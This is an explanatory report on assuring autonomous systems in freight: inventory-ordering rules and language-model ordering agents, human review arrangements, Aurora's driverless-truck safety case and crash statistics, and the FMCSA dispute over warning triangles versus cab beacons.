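# Assuring autonomous AI agents that manage freight and supply chains

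## How freight is moved, and what assurance means

Supply chain management is the work of getting goods from producers to buyers. It includes forecasting demand, ordering stock, choosing suppliers and carriers, running warehouses and moving freight. Companies have used software for parts of this for decades. More recently, they have begun to automate whole decisions and sometimes the physical work. Some trucks now drive themselves, robots carry goods through warehouses, and trained models calculate how much to buy.

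An AI agent is software that plans, decides and acts over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. This is roughly the working definition in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which notes that there is no settled definition. Assurance is the evidence needed to trust such a system with freight for a stated use, and the checking of that evidence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, and the goal in the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* is "justified confidence". The stated use matters because a truck that is fit for a dry motorway may be unfit for a city in snow, and an ordering system that did well in a quiet year may do badly in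 a shortage.

### One pallet, from factory to shop

Before a pallet of shampoo moves, a person or program at the shop's head office decides how much to order and from which supplier. Both are planning decisions, and if either is bad, nobody will notice for days.

The shampoo then has to be moved by truck. The shipper is the company that needs the goods moved, and the carrier is the company that moves them. The shipper may use a broker, who chooses the carrier and keeps part of the price. *Reducing uncertainty in freight transportation procurement* (Caplice, 2021) reports that the United States has over 300,000 registered carriers, and that 91 per cent of the firms that haul full truckloads own six trucks or fewer.

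Most large shippers deal with this by holding an annual auction, which takes a median of 16 weeks. Carriers bid for each lane, meaning each pair of origin and destination, and optimisation software allots the lanes. This produces a routing guide, which lists the winner for each lane, followed by the losing bidders as backups. When a load is ready, the shipper's transport software offers it to the winner, who can refuse because these contracts fix a price but not a volume. If the winner refuses, the software offers the load to the backups in order. If they all refuse, the load goes to the spot market, usually through a broker, at a price for that one trip. In any given month, 10 to 24 per cent of truckload volume moves on the spot market.

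Choosing a carrier is a planning decision, but it puts a particular truck, in a particular condition, on a public road, which is why people hurt in crashes have sued brokers over the choice. Choosing the route is also planning. Driving it is a physical act, whether a person or a Level 4 driving system does it. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human to take over.

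The two kinds of work alternate at the warehouse. *Warehouse Functions and Flows*, a textbook chapter, describes the steps in order. Workers unload the pallet, count the goods against the purchase order, check for damage and record the delivery in the warehouse management system. That software chooses a storage slot based on weight, size and how fast the product sells, and a worker or robot carries the pallet there. When the shop's order comes in, software decides which items to collect together and which worker or machine should fetch them. People or machines then pick, pack and load the items. Some pallets skip storage and go straight from one truck to another (cross-docking). The rest stay for weeks or months in a warehouse, or for days or even hours in a distribution centre, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Warehouses and Distribution Centers*.

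When a forklift hits a rack, the damage is immediate and visible. Planning errors are harder to notice, and they can start with a physical mistake. If a worker miscounts a pallet at the door, the stock record is wrong, and so is the next order based on it.

### How much to order

The usual textbook rule for how much to order is the order-up-to policy, under which a business orders enough each day to bring stock back to a fixed target. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) uses a version with round numbers for a simulated chain of retailer, wholesaler, importer and factory. The retailer's customers buy 4 units a day on average. An order takes two days to reach the wholesaler and the goods take two days to come back, so the lead time, the time from placing an order to receiving the goods, is four days.

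target = (4 units a day × 4 days) + safety stock of 4 = 20

The 16 covers what customers will probably buy before today's order arrives, and the other 4 are in case they buy more.

The policy compares this target with the stock on the shelf plus the supply line (goods on order that have not yet arrived), minus the backlog (goods customers have ordered but not yet received).

order = 20 − (stock on hand + supply line − backlog)

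Suppose the shop has 7 units on hand, 9 on the way and no backlog. That makes 16, so it orders 4. A buyer who counted only the 7 on the shelf would order 13, and would order about as many again tomorrow because none of the 13 would have arrived. People do make this mistake, and when each company in a chain makes it, it contributes to the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow from the shop back towards the factory.

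The safety stock depends on costs. In this simulation a unit in stock costs 0.5 a day and a unit of backlog costs 1.0, so the cheapest plan accepts a shortage about one time in three (0.5 ÷ 1.5). This gives a calculated safety stock of 2. But when Joo and colleagues tested different targets on 400 simulated runs of demand, 4 was cheaper for the retailer, because the wholesaler sometimes runs short itself and delivers late. The error in this one-line rule was found only by testing it in the supply chain it was meant to run.

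With a fixed target, the shop orders as much as it sold, such as 5 units after selling 5. A company can also let the target follow a forecast. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) formalizes this with a target that typically covers expected demand over the lead time plus the gap between reviews, and a forecast that is a smoothed average of past orders. A day of heavy sales then depletes stock and also raises the target, so the shop orders more than it sold.

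### Four kinds of software

The order-up-to policy is a written rule, so anyone can read it and work out in advance what it will order. The same numbers always produce the same order. The policy accepts only numbers, however. A buyer can tell a colleague that a port may close next week, but someone has to turn that warning into a number before the policy can use it.

Optimisation software goes further. People specify a goal, such as the lowest total cost, and limits, such as giving no carrier more loads than it has trucks for. The program then searches for the best plan within those limits, as in the yearly carrier auction. People can still inspect the goal and the limits. When the plan is bad, the fault often lies in what they entered, such as a forecast of volumes that never materialised.

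A learned planner is software whose ordering, routing or selection decisions come from a trained model. One common way to train it is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries many orders on past or simulated demand and is adjusted to favour those that score well on a measure such as profit. The trained planner may outperform the formula, but no line of its code shows why it ordered 25 rather than 20, so checking it mostly means observing its decisions in as many situations as the checker can think of.

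Language-model agents are also learned planners, though they were trained mostly on text rather than inventory data. They can use a weather warning or a product description directly. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a standard ordering formula on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, some built from real demand data. On a normalised profit score, the formula got 0.445, the language model (Gemini 3 Flash) got 0.494, and a model that saw the formula's recommendation and could override it got 0.538. The language model was better than the formula at noticing that demand had shifted, that swimwear is seasonal or that a shipment had gone missing. It was worse at keeping track of the supply line, and it sometimes mistook noise for a trend. Newer models have come out since, so the size of these gaps will probably date quickly.

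*Reliability and Effectiveness* represents an AI agent as an order-up-to policy with a "decision shock" added to the target. The shock can represent extra caution, or the agent interpreting the same stock figures differently on another run. Variation between runs makes such an agent harder to test, because one good run is weak evidence about the next.

Companies mostly use older methods such as formulas. Baek and colleagues describe the normal arrangement as one in which a formula makes a recommendation and an expert makes the final decision. Much of the evidence about language models that place orders comes from simulations. A "planning agent" here is a learned planner that can carry out its own decisions, for example by placing an order itself, and it starts to matter who is checking the planner once it can do this.

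### Who looks at the decision

Human review can come before a decision takes effect, after it, or only when the system flags an exception.

In the first arrangement, a purchase order goes out only if a buyer approves it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call such a person a gate. If approval isn't required but the buyer can still stop the process, the buyer is a switch. The difference is easy to miss on a screen, because an order that waits for a click and an order that goes out in ten minutes unless someone cancels it might appear in the same window with the same two buttons. If the buyer is away, the first order waits and the second goes out.

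Approval gates are slow, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), reviewers who must approve every decision start rubber-stamping as the volume rises. IMDA suggests that companies track how often reviewers reject or change a decision and how long each review takes. That seems sensible, but a very good ordering system would also produce a low rejection rate, so a low rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are rubber-stamping.

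Review by exception lets a few people cover many decisions. IMDA gives the example of a delivery route twice as long as the median, which a person should review before the truck leaves. The weakness of this approach is that the flag has to separate bad actions from merely unusual ones. IMDA also describes an agent that makes up an inventory figure and so reorders too much or too little. If that order looks normal, the system won't flag it.

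Review afterwards means reading the logs each week or auditing a sample. Reviewers can find patterns that no single decision would reveal and change the system's settings for next time, but they can't call back a truck that has already left.

Real arrangements mix these, and the labels can mislead. Supply Chain Management Review's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (2026) describes software that watches a manufacturer's sales all day and alerts planners only when a target is at risk. When demand in one region runs ahead of plan, the software projects a stockout within 14 days and recommends moving 1,000 units from another distribution centre. Planners then approve the move. By Baum and Laux's test, those planners are a gate for the transfer but not for the software's many unreported judgements that all is well, which nobody has to approve and a planner may never look at.

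Dayos, a company in IMDA's guidance, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles 60 per cent of tickets alone, with an audit every two weeks. An engineer must sign off on another 30 per cent before the agent acts, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent. Freight would need its own sorting, because a purchase order may be easy to cancel in the first hour and impossible to cancel after the factory has started work.

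### What counts as assurance

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined setting. The company that built the system usually writes it. UL 4600, a standard for writing safety cases for autonomous products, has covered trucks since its third edition, according to *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023). UL Standards & Engagement expects a safety case for a whole fleet to answer thousands of questions, such as what happens when mud covers a sensor.

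Product standards set out technical requirements that many makers share. In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. Accreditation is a check on the bodies that do the assessing. There is little of it in AI. The UK government found in September 2025 that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a body accredited by the national accreditation service.

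A permit lets a particular company do a particular thing. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reported that Aurora and Kodiak had received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules behind them. Those rules also let companies apply to deploy driverless heavy trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). An exemption excuses a company from a rule that would otherwise apply to it. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) can grant one for up to five years, after public comment, if it finds that safety would likely be at least as good as under the rule.

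Liability comes last, after harm has occurred, when a court decides who pays. It can apply to decisions that no inspector reviewed, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand.

Permits and product checks mostly apply to physical things, such as trucks and robot arms. Ordering goods needs no permit, so it is less obvious where assurance for a planning decision should come from. It helps to ask the same four questions about trucks and purchase orders: what someone claims, what evidence supports the claim, who judges that evidence, and who answers for failure.

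The target of 20 can serve as a test case for the four questions. The claim is that 20 is the cheapest target for that retailer in normal weather, and it does not extend to a typhoon. The evidence is the search over 400 simulated runs. So far, the only judges are the researchers who built the simulation, and nobody is responsible for failure because no real shampoo was moved. If a real shop put the same number into its ordering system, the first three answers might not change, but the shop would be responsible for failure because it pays for the empty shelf or the unsold stock.

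## Aurora's safety case for driverless trucks

Aurora Innovation develops the Aurora Driver, a Level 4 driving system that it fits to heavy trucks from established manufacturers. On May 1, 2025, Aurora announced that these trucks were hauling freight for paying customers between Dallas and Houston with nobody driving. Lockridge (2025), in *Aurora Autonomous Trucks Are Delivering Without a Driver*, reported that Aurora had first "closed" its safety case, meaning that it had finished the argument and accepted it. Aurora itself wrote the safety case, judged its evidence and decided to launch.

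### From one claim to 460

Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) starts from a single claim, that the company's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. "Acceptably safe" vehicles still carry some risk. Aurora compares this to a shower with a non-slip floor, where people can still fall but rarely do. The claim doesn't include a crash rate, so its meaning depends on how Aurora defines "acceptably safe".

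Aurora divides the claim into five principles and divides each of those further. Nat Beuse, the company's chief safety officer, gave the totals in a talk at MIT. Beuse (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, counted 460 claims:

| Principle | What Aurora has to show | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The truck is acceptably safe in normal driving | 239 |
| Fail-safe | It stays acceptably safe when something breaks | 45 |
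| Continuously improving | Aurora finds safety problems, evaluates them and fixes them | 57 |
| Resilient | The truck copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 79 |
| Trustworthy | The company itself deserves trust | 40 |

Each claim's number shows its path down from the top. Claim G1.4.1.4.2, that only qualified operators have access to the trucks and their keys, is four levels below the first principle. Each path ends in documents and test results, and Aurora wants two kinds of this evidence. Product evidence, such as a specification or a test result, is about the truck. Process evidence, such as an internal audit of whether the testers followed their procedure, is about how people produced the product evidence.

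Aurora gives claim G3.1 as an example: "Safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety." One such indicator is the rate of hard braking. A single hard stop may have prevented a crash, but a rising rate suggests that something has changed. Product evidence for G3.1 could be the braking rates for each software version, and process evidence could be a record that someone investigated the last rise.

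Aurora tests its claims about driving. In an example from Beuse's slides, a simulated truck comes upon a vehicle stopped in its lane. Engineers set the minimum response they expect and compare the software's response with it. Then they vary the scene by moving the stopped vehicle, adding cones on one side or both, putting traffic alongside or changing the curve of the road. If the software passes, Aurora attaches the result to the requirement as evidence.

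The claims in Aurora's safety case depend on how the truck is used. Aurora (2022) put the number at about 200 for trucks with a safety operator aboard, almost 500 for trucks without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run themselves. Taking the operator out removes the claim about keys and those about operator training, but adds a larger number about what the truck must do alone.

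### Limits, backups and remote help

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), published shortly before the launch, describes the trucks' operational design domain, the setting that the safety case covers. The first route connected a terminal south of Dallas with one north of Houston, so most of the driving was on the highway. The trucks cruise at 65 miles an hour and may reach 75 to merge or overtake. At launch they could run driverless in sustained winds up to 25 miles an hour and gusts up to 35. Aurora does not send them out when roads are icy, and the software blocks self-driving on unapproved roads.

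The weather limits mattered commercially. Aurora planned to start driverless operation in bad weather during 2025, but FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reports that the company was still validating operation in rain and heavy wind that October.

Within these limits, a partly learned planner chooses how to drive. It learns its driving style from recordings of expert drivers, while engineers encode firm rules, such as stopping at red lights, as "invariants". An inspector can read the invariants but can check the learned part only by testing it, as with a learned ordering system.

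The trucks carry duplicate steering, braking, power, communication and computing systems in case one breaks down. The value of a duplicate depends on the two systems failing independently. Suppose each of two braking systems fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together on one trip in 100 million. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other system, such as a shared software fault, both fail on about one trip in a million. Aurora considers the risk of such shared failures very small. An outside reviewer should examine that claim most closely, because the rest of the arithmetic is easy.

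When the truck detects a serious fault, it tries to reach a "minimal risk condition". This usually means leaving the highway for a pull-over spot that Aurora has chosen in advance, or stopping on the shoulder if it can't get that far. Flashing lights then warn other traffic. Aurora needed an exemption to use them in place of the triangles a driver would set out.

Specialists at a command centre watch the fleet whenever trucks are on the road. They can see the sensor feeds and suggest how to handle problems such as an unusual road closure, but they cannot drive the truck, and it follows a suggestion only if its own software finds the action safe. In Baum and Laux's terms, the specialists are a gate only after a fault has stopped the truck, because it then needs their clearance to set off again. Senator Edward Markey sent questions about these operators to self-driving companies in February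 2026, and Aurora answered by letter.

### Closing the case

Aurora assigns each claim to an internal team, which gathers the evidence. The company then assesses whether the evidence is good enough. A Safety Review Board of senior Aurora managers follows progress every quarter and decides whether to launch, launch with restrictions, or wait.

Aurora can close its safety case even if some tests failed. When a requirement fails its test, Aurora identifies the risk, and the board can have it fixed, reduce it or accept it. Any real safety case has to allow for this, since some risk always remains. But two companies could both announce closed cases after accepting very different risks, and an outsider could not tell the difference from the announcements.

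Percentages are even harder to interpret. Aurora used to publish an "Autonomy Readiness Measure", which stood at 93 per cent for the Dallas to Houston route in mid-January 2024, according to Beuse. Aurora launched more than 15 months later. In September 2026 Kodiak, a rival developer of driverless trucks, reported that its own safety case was 93 per cent complete. Kodiak says it will remove the safety observers from its trucks between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2026, about three months after that report.

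The two companies may well be measuring different things, and Beuse's slides give no formula for Aurora's figure. If the figure were simply the percentage of claims finished, the remaining 7 per cent would be about 32 of the 460 claims. A missing training record would then lower the score as much as a missing test of whether the truck stops for a person lying in the lane. Teams probably finish the easy claims first, so the last few percentage points may take the longest.

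The percentage of claims completed can also rise because the total falls. Aurora's driverless case had almost 500 claims in 2022 and 460 in 2024. If 428 claims were finished, the case would be 86 per cent complete with a total of 500 and 93 per cent complete with a total of 460, with no new evidence. Nothing suggests that Aurora cut claims to raise the percentage, and merging overlapping claims is sensible. But the percentage measures how much of the case is finished, not the probability that the truck is safe. Aurora's own rules require a finished case before launch, so 93 per cent is not enough.

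### Who outside Aurora saw it

Accounts differ on how much Aurora gave regulators. Lockridge reported that Aurora briefed the FMCSA, two other federal safety agencies and Texas authorities on the system's readiness. Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* reported that the company shared the safety case with regulators. Sharing it could have meant handing over hundreds of claims with their evidence, while a briefing could have been an hour of slides. Neither report mentions an agency assessing the evidence or approving the launch. In Europe, an authority would have to assess and approve a new type of vehicle before it went on sale.

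In June 2024 Aurora hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to audit its safety management system, which is its procedures for reporting hazards, assigning responsibility and making decisions about risk. Over two months the auditors read documents and interviewed the chief executive and randomly chosen staff. A TÜV SÜD director, quoted by Business Wire, said Aurora had consistently followed the industry's guidance. The audit is good evidence for the "trustworthy" branch of the safety case, but much weaker evidence that the truck can detect a pedestrian at night, because a company can follow its procedures well and still have flaws in its software.

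Edge Case, a company that assesses the safety of autonomous systems, announced an outside review of the safety case itself in June 2026, more than a year after the launch. Over three months, it examined the structure of the whole case and checked a sample of claims that it chose. It concluded that the case was well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained. The announcement does not give the sample size or list any problems the reviewers found.

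Aurora paid Edge Case for the review, which is normal, since companies also pay their financial auditors. It is less usual that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no role in choosing projects or in the content of its reports. Even so, an accounting firm with a client's chief executive on its board would struggle to call its audit of that client independent. The review still has some value because Edge Case had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff, but a second review by a firm without that tie would add a good deal of assurance.

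Waymo (2025), the robotaxi company, instead had TÜV SÜD audit how it creates, supports and manages its safety claims. The auditors used guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, a 2026 SAE paper, states that systematic methods for evaluating safety cases are underdeveloped and proposes a three-stage method.

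The standards are more useful for deciding what to ask than for judging whether an answer is good enough. UL 4600, for example, contains many questions but sets no maximum crash rate. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a dead sensor, while ISO 21448 deals with harm when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera's software misreads the scene. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, brings together guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems. A recent AVSC best practice concentrates on the lowest-level claims, which need hard evidence. *Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025) says that Aurora helped write the best practice and that it works with either of the two common ways of laying out a safety case. These standards are voluntary in the United States, and Aurora assessed its own conformance to several of them.

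### The record so far

Aurora's trucks had driven about 1,200 miles without a driver when the company announced the service. A couple of weeks later Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, asked Aurora to put an observer back in the driver's seat of its trucks, and Aurora agreed. Aurora said that no safety or technical problem had prompted the request, and that the observer only monitored the trip and helped if the truck broke down.

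By October 2025 the trucks had covered more than 100,000 driverless miles, and Aurora had added a route from Fort Worth to El Paso. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reported that Urmson expected 10 trucks to be running driverless by the end of that year. The total reached 250,000 miles in January 2026 and nearly 440,000 by the end of June. These totals include trips with an observer in the front seat, since Aurora counts a mile as driverless when nobody on board drives.

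Aurora bought trucks from another manufacturer, International, so that it could run without observers. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Aurora would wait for a closed safety case for these trucks before running them without observers. Aurora launched them on July 22, 2026, starting between Dallas and Houston. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that the new equipment costs about half as much as the old and is designed to last a million miles. That is more than twice the distance the whole fleet had driven without a driver by that summer.

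On some trips, a roadside assistance specialist still rides in the back seat but neither drives nor supervises, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). Aurora counts ten routes between five pairs of cities, now reaching as far as Phoenix and Laredo. A week after the launch, Urmson said that 25 trucks were operating, a handful of them new, and forecast a couple of hundred by the end of the year. The day before, Paccar's chief executive had said that his company did not yet plan to remove drivers, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

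A safety record needs a count of collisions as well as a mileage total, but neither of Transport Topics' July articles includes a collision count. Aurora has to report certain crashes to federal and state regulators. Any count also depends on which crashes are included. If a car runs into the back of a correctly driven truck, the collision belongs in a count of all crashes but not in a count of crashes the truck caused. A company that reports only the crashes its trucks caused has decided for itself who was at fault.

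### What the miles can show

The case most favourable to Aurora would be that some kind of crash has never happened in N driverless miles. This record would rule out high rates of such crashes, though it wouldn't prove that the rate is zero. A simple rule gives the lowest rate that can be ruled out.

Assume that crashes happen at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in N miles is e^(−rN). Now find the rate at which a clean record would have been only 5 per cent likely:

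e^(−rN) = 0.05, so rN ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/N

The 95 per cent upper bound is the crash rate above which a crash-free record would have less than a one in twenty chance of occurring. With 250,000 crash-free miles the bound is 12 crashes per million miles, and with 440,000 it is just under 7.

These bounds are far too loose to be useful for fatal crashes. A round-number assumption is that human-driven large trucks have 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

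| Miles without a fatal crash | Highest rate not ruled out, per 100 million miles | Compared with the assumed human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1,200 | 800 times |
| 440,000 | about 680 | about 450 times |
| 40 million | 7.5 | 5 times |
| 200 million | 1.5 | equal |

Almost any truck would drive 440,000 miles without killing anyone. Even a system ten times as deadly as the assumed human average would have about a 94% chance of doing so.

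Even a fleet much safer than human drivers might also fail to complete the 200 million miles in the last row without a fatal crash. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three fatal crashes over that distance, so it would have only a 5 per cent chance of having none. A fleet ten times safer would have about a three in four chance. If one fatal crash happened, the distance needed to show that the fleet matched human drivers would rise to about 316 million miles.

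How long that takes depends on how many miles the fleet drives. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 200,000 miles a year, would cover 40 million miles a year and need five years. If human truckers have a certain type of minor crash once every million miles, the same fleet would need only 3 million miles without one, or about a month. The road record could therefore soon provide useful evidence about scrapes and low-speed collisions, but it would still provide very little evidence about deaths.

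The rule also assumes that the rate stays the same, but Aurora keeps changing the truck. Each software release drives slightly differently, and the trucks launched in July 2026 have new sensors and a new chassis, so it isn't obvious how many of the earlier miles should count for them. Comparing Aurora with the average for all large trucks can also mislead, because that average includes driving on city streets and in snowstorms, whereas Aurora has chosen long stretches of interstate and avoids ice. If human truckers have half the average fatal-crash rate on those roads in that weather, Aurora would need 400 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it matches them.

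### Can simulation carry the rest?

Aurora accepts that road miles alone cannot show that its trucks are safe, because the most dangerous situations are also the rarest. Its engineers therefore turn events from the road into simulations and vary them. For crashes its trucks have never met, Aurora builds thousands of variations using the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's classification of collision types. On closed tracks, it practises encounters with people lying in the road, which its trucks had never come across in traffic. When a safety operator takes over during testing, engineers can replay the moment to see what the software would have done.

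Aurora also examined fatal collisions involving human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas to Houston route between 2018 and 2022. It found 29 in which its system, the Aurora Driver, could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. Aurora recreated these crashes in simulation and reports that its system would have prevented all of them.

That result is encouraging, but the 3/N rule applies to it too. With no failures in 29 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in ten, even if the 29 were a fair sample of future dangers. They probably weren't, since every one began with a human's mistake, and an alert machine should do well in crashes that began with a tired or distracted driver. The 29 cases cannot reveal the mistakes that a machine would make and a person would not.

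Aurora's own hazard analysis, which follows ISO 21448, has a category for situations that its engineers have not thought of and that the truck would handle badly. Aurora gives the example of a developer who never considered that trucks carry windmill blades, so the software tracks such a load wrongly. Aurora's trucks have in fact met such loads and can handle them. Testers would not find this case by working through a list of human crash types or by trying a million variations on a stopped car. Aurora says these unforeseen situations are the core challenge.

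The 3 million miles that Aurora's trucks drove with safety operators aboard are more useful here, because real roads contain situations nobody planned. If replays showed that the operators had never prevented a particular kind of crash, the upper bound on its rate would be one per million miles. For deaths, that is still 67 times the assumed human rate. The replays also depend on simulating what would have happened if the operators had not intervened.

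Near misses are the most promising way to close the gap because they happen often enough to measure. Before a release, Aurora could use its simulator to predict how often the trucks will brake hard or pass too close to another vehicle over the next 100,000 miles, then publish the prediction and the outcome. A series of accurate predictions would be a reason to trust the simulator's predictions of events that have not happened yet, but it would not be proof, because a fatal crash may have different causes from a hard stop.

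The strength of the safety case varies by branch. The claims about broken hardware are fairly easy to test, because engineers can repeatedly disable a steering motor on a test track. The claims about driving well in unexpected situations are harder to test, because someone has to think of each situation first, and so far Aurora's own employees have done most of that. Edge Case chose which claims to check, but its announcement mentions no driving scenarios of its own. Scenarios that outsiders wrote and scored, and that Aurora's engineers had never seen, would be a harder test of how the trucks handle unexpected situations than another million variations from Aurora.

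## The warning-triangle rule and United States regulation of driverless trucks

Aurora's trucks could haul freight without a federal agency's approval of their driving software, but Aurora needed permission from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) for them to stop on the shoulder without setting out warning triangles. Getting lasting permission took three and a half years.

The rule applies whenever a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than ordinary traffic. The driver must switch on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, set out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles. One goes about 10 feet from the truck on the traffic side, another 100 feet behind it and the last 100 feet ahead, according to Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026). If the truck is within 500 feet of a curve or the crest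 of a hill, the driver must put a triangle 100 to 500 feet away in that direction, so that other motorists see it before they see the truck. A truck with nobody aboard cannot set out triangles. Aurora wanted to use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead, but another rule requires a truck's exterior lamps to burn steadily.

To get an exemption, Aurora had to describe its substitute for warning triangles and supply evidence that it would likely be at least as safe as following the rule. Evidence that beacons are better than no warning would not be enough.

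### The refusal of December 2024

Waymo, which was also developing trucks, applied jointly with Aurora, and FMCSA asked for comments in March 2023. The agency received 51 comments, of which 25 supported the request, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) explains why the agency refused the request.

Each company submitted a study. Waymo paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to have 48 people drive on a test track and come upon a stopped truck in their lane, on the shoulder, or on the shoulder after a curve. In daylight at the curve, all 12 drivers in the triangle group noticed the truck, but only 9 of 12 in the beacon group did. FMCSA called the beacon result significantly worse, but the groups are too small to support that. If three of the 24 drivers would have missed the truck with either device, all three would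 land in the beacon group by chance about one time in nine.

The small sample didn't help the applicants either, because they had to show that beacons were probably as good as warning triangles. Even if all 12 drivers had noticed the beacons, the same result would occur 7 per cent of the time with a device that one driver in five misses.

Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used its sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. It tested each device for eight minutes at each of four places, by day and by night, for a total of 64 minutes per device. Overall, the response to beacons was 2.75 per cent higher than to triangles. FMCSA pointed out that triangles did better in five of the eight scenarios, though by small margins. That is weak evidence against beacons, because if the two devices were equally effective, triangles would do better in at least five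 of eight scenarios about 36 per cent of the time by chance.

The agency's much better objection, which a lighting suppliers' group had raised in its comment, was that neither study measured how motorists react to a stopped truck with no warning device. If 60 per cent of drivers move over for any stopped truck with its hazard lights on, beacons and triangles would both score about 60 per cent and appear equivalent, even if neither had any effect.

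The studies also left out the situations where a cab light is most likely to fail as a warning. One of Aurora's curves appeared to have a posted limit of 75 miles an hour, which would mean it wasn't sharp. Neither study tried different trailer heights or reported the weather. In both studies, people switched on the lights, so neither showed that the software would do so in time.

The position of a warning device matters more than its brightness. On a truck with a 53-foot trailer, a cab beacon is roughly 155 feet further from an approaching car than a triangle placed 100 feet behind the trailer. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. On a straight road at night, a bright beacon visible from half a mile away easily makes up the difference. It can't do so around a blind bend, which hides the beacon. A truck driver could have placed a triangle there as much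 as 500 feet behind the trailer, where an approaching car would reach it nearly six seconds before the cab.

FMCSA refused partly because the request was so broad. The companies had asked it to let any company running Level 4 trucks anywhere in the country use "any configuration of similar effectiveness". FMCSA replied that it could not monitor an undefined device and that it rarely grants exemptions to a whole industry. It said it would consider a narrower request for a better defined beacon.

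### A short waiver that lasted a year

Aurora sued FMCSA over the refusal. In October 2025 the agency granted a three-month waiver, and Aurora said it would drop the suit, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025).

A waiver has to meet the same safety test as an exemption and be in the public interest, but FMCSA can grant one without asking for comments. The law limits a waiver to three months and describes it as being for "nonemergency and unique events". FMCSA renewed the beacon waiver in January, April and July 2026, so beacons were legal for a year. Hauling freight between Dallas and Houston every day hardly seems like a unique event. The public also had no chance to comment until the beacons had been in use for six months.

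The waiver's conditions address several of the complaints from 2024. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) set the colour and brightness of the beacons and required them to be at least 100 inches from the ground and to have a second power source. The trucks had to stay mainly on interstates and could not carry hazardous materials or pull double trailers. Carriers had to report within five days any crash that happened while the beacons were on or should have been on. After each term they had to report how often, where and why the beacons came on, and any malfunctions, but they could ask FMCSA to keep the figures confidential.

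The breadth of the permission hardly changed. Any other carrier with Level 4 trucks could join by certifying that it would comply, and could start within one business day of FMCSA receiving its notice. Kodiak joined. The terms give conditions but no reasons, and a new president had taken office since the refusal, so it is hard to tell how much of the reversal came from better safeguards and how much from new officials.

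### What ten hours of flashing can show

Aurora applied for a five-year exemption and offered its record under the first waiver as evidence. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) summarises that record. Between October 10, 2025 and January 9, 2026, Aurora ran 34 trucks for over 500,000 miles, and their beacons flashed for nearly 10 hours in total. Aurora knew of no malfunctions, and no truck was in a collision while stopped with its beacons on. FMCSA added that no carrier had reported a crash under the waivers by mid-April 2026.

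The mileage is the less relevant number, as a beacon does nothing while the truck is moving. People must also have been driving or supervising for at least half of the 500,000 miles, because Aurora's driverless total since its launch had reached only 250,000 miles by January.

The relevant exposure is time spent stopped. The 3/N rule used earlier for road miles also applies to hours. No collisions in 10 hours rules out only rates above 0.3 an hour, or one collision every 3 hours and 20 minutes, and nobody supposed that the rate with beacons was that high.

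Waiting for more hours of beacon use won't help much. At the same rate of use, each truck's beacons flash for about 1.2 hours a year. Aurora told FMCSA that it had 109 trucks, expected more than 200 by the end of 2026 and could have thousands within five years. If 2,000 trucks ran for five years without one of these collisions, their roughly 11,800 hours of flashing would rule out only rates above one collision per 3,900 hours.

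The record is better evidence that the lights work, but the notice gives their total running time, not the number of stops. If the average stop lasted 20 minutes, there were about 30 stops, and a beacon that fails one time in ten could still work 30 times in a row.

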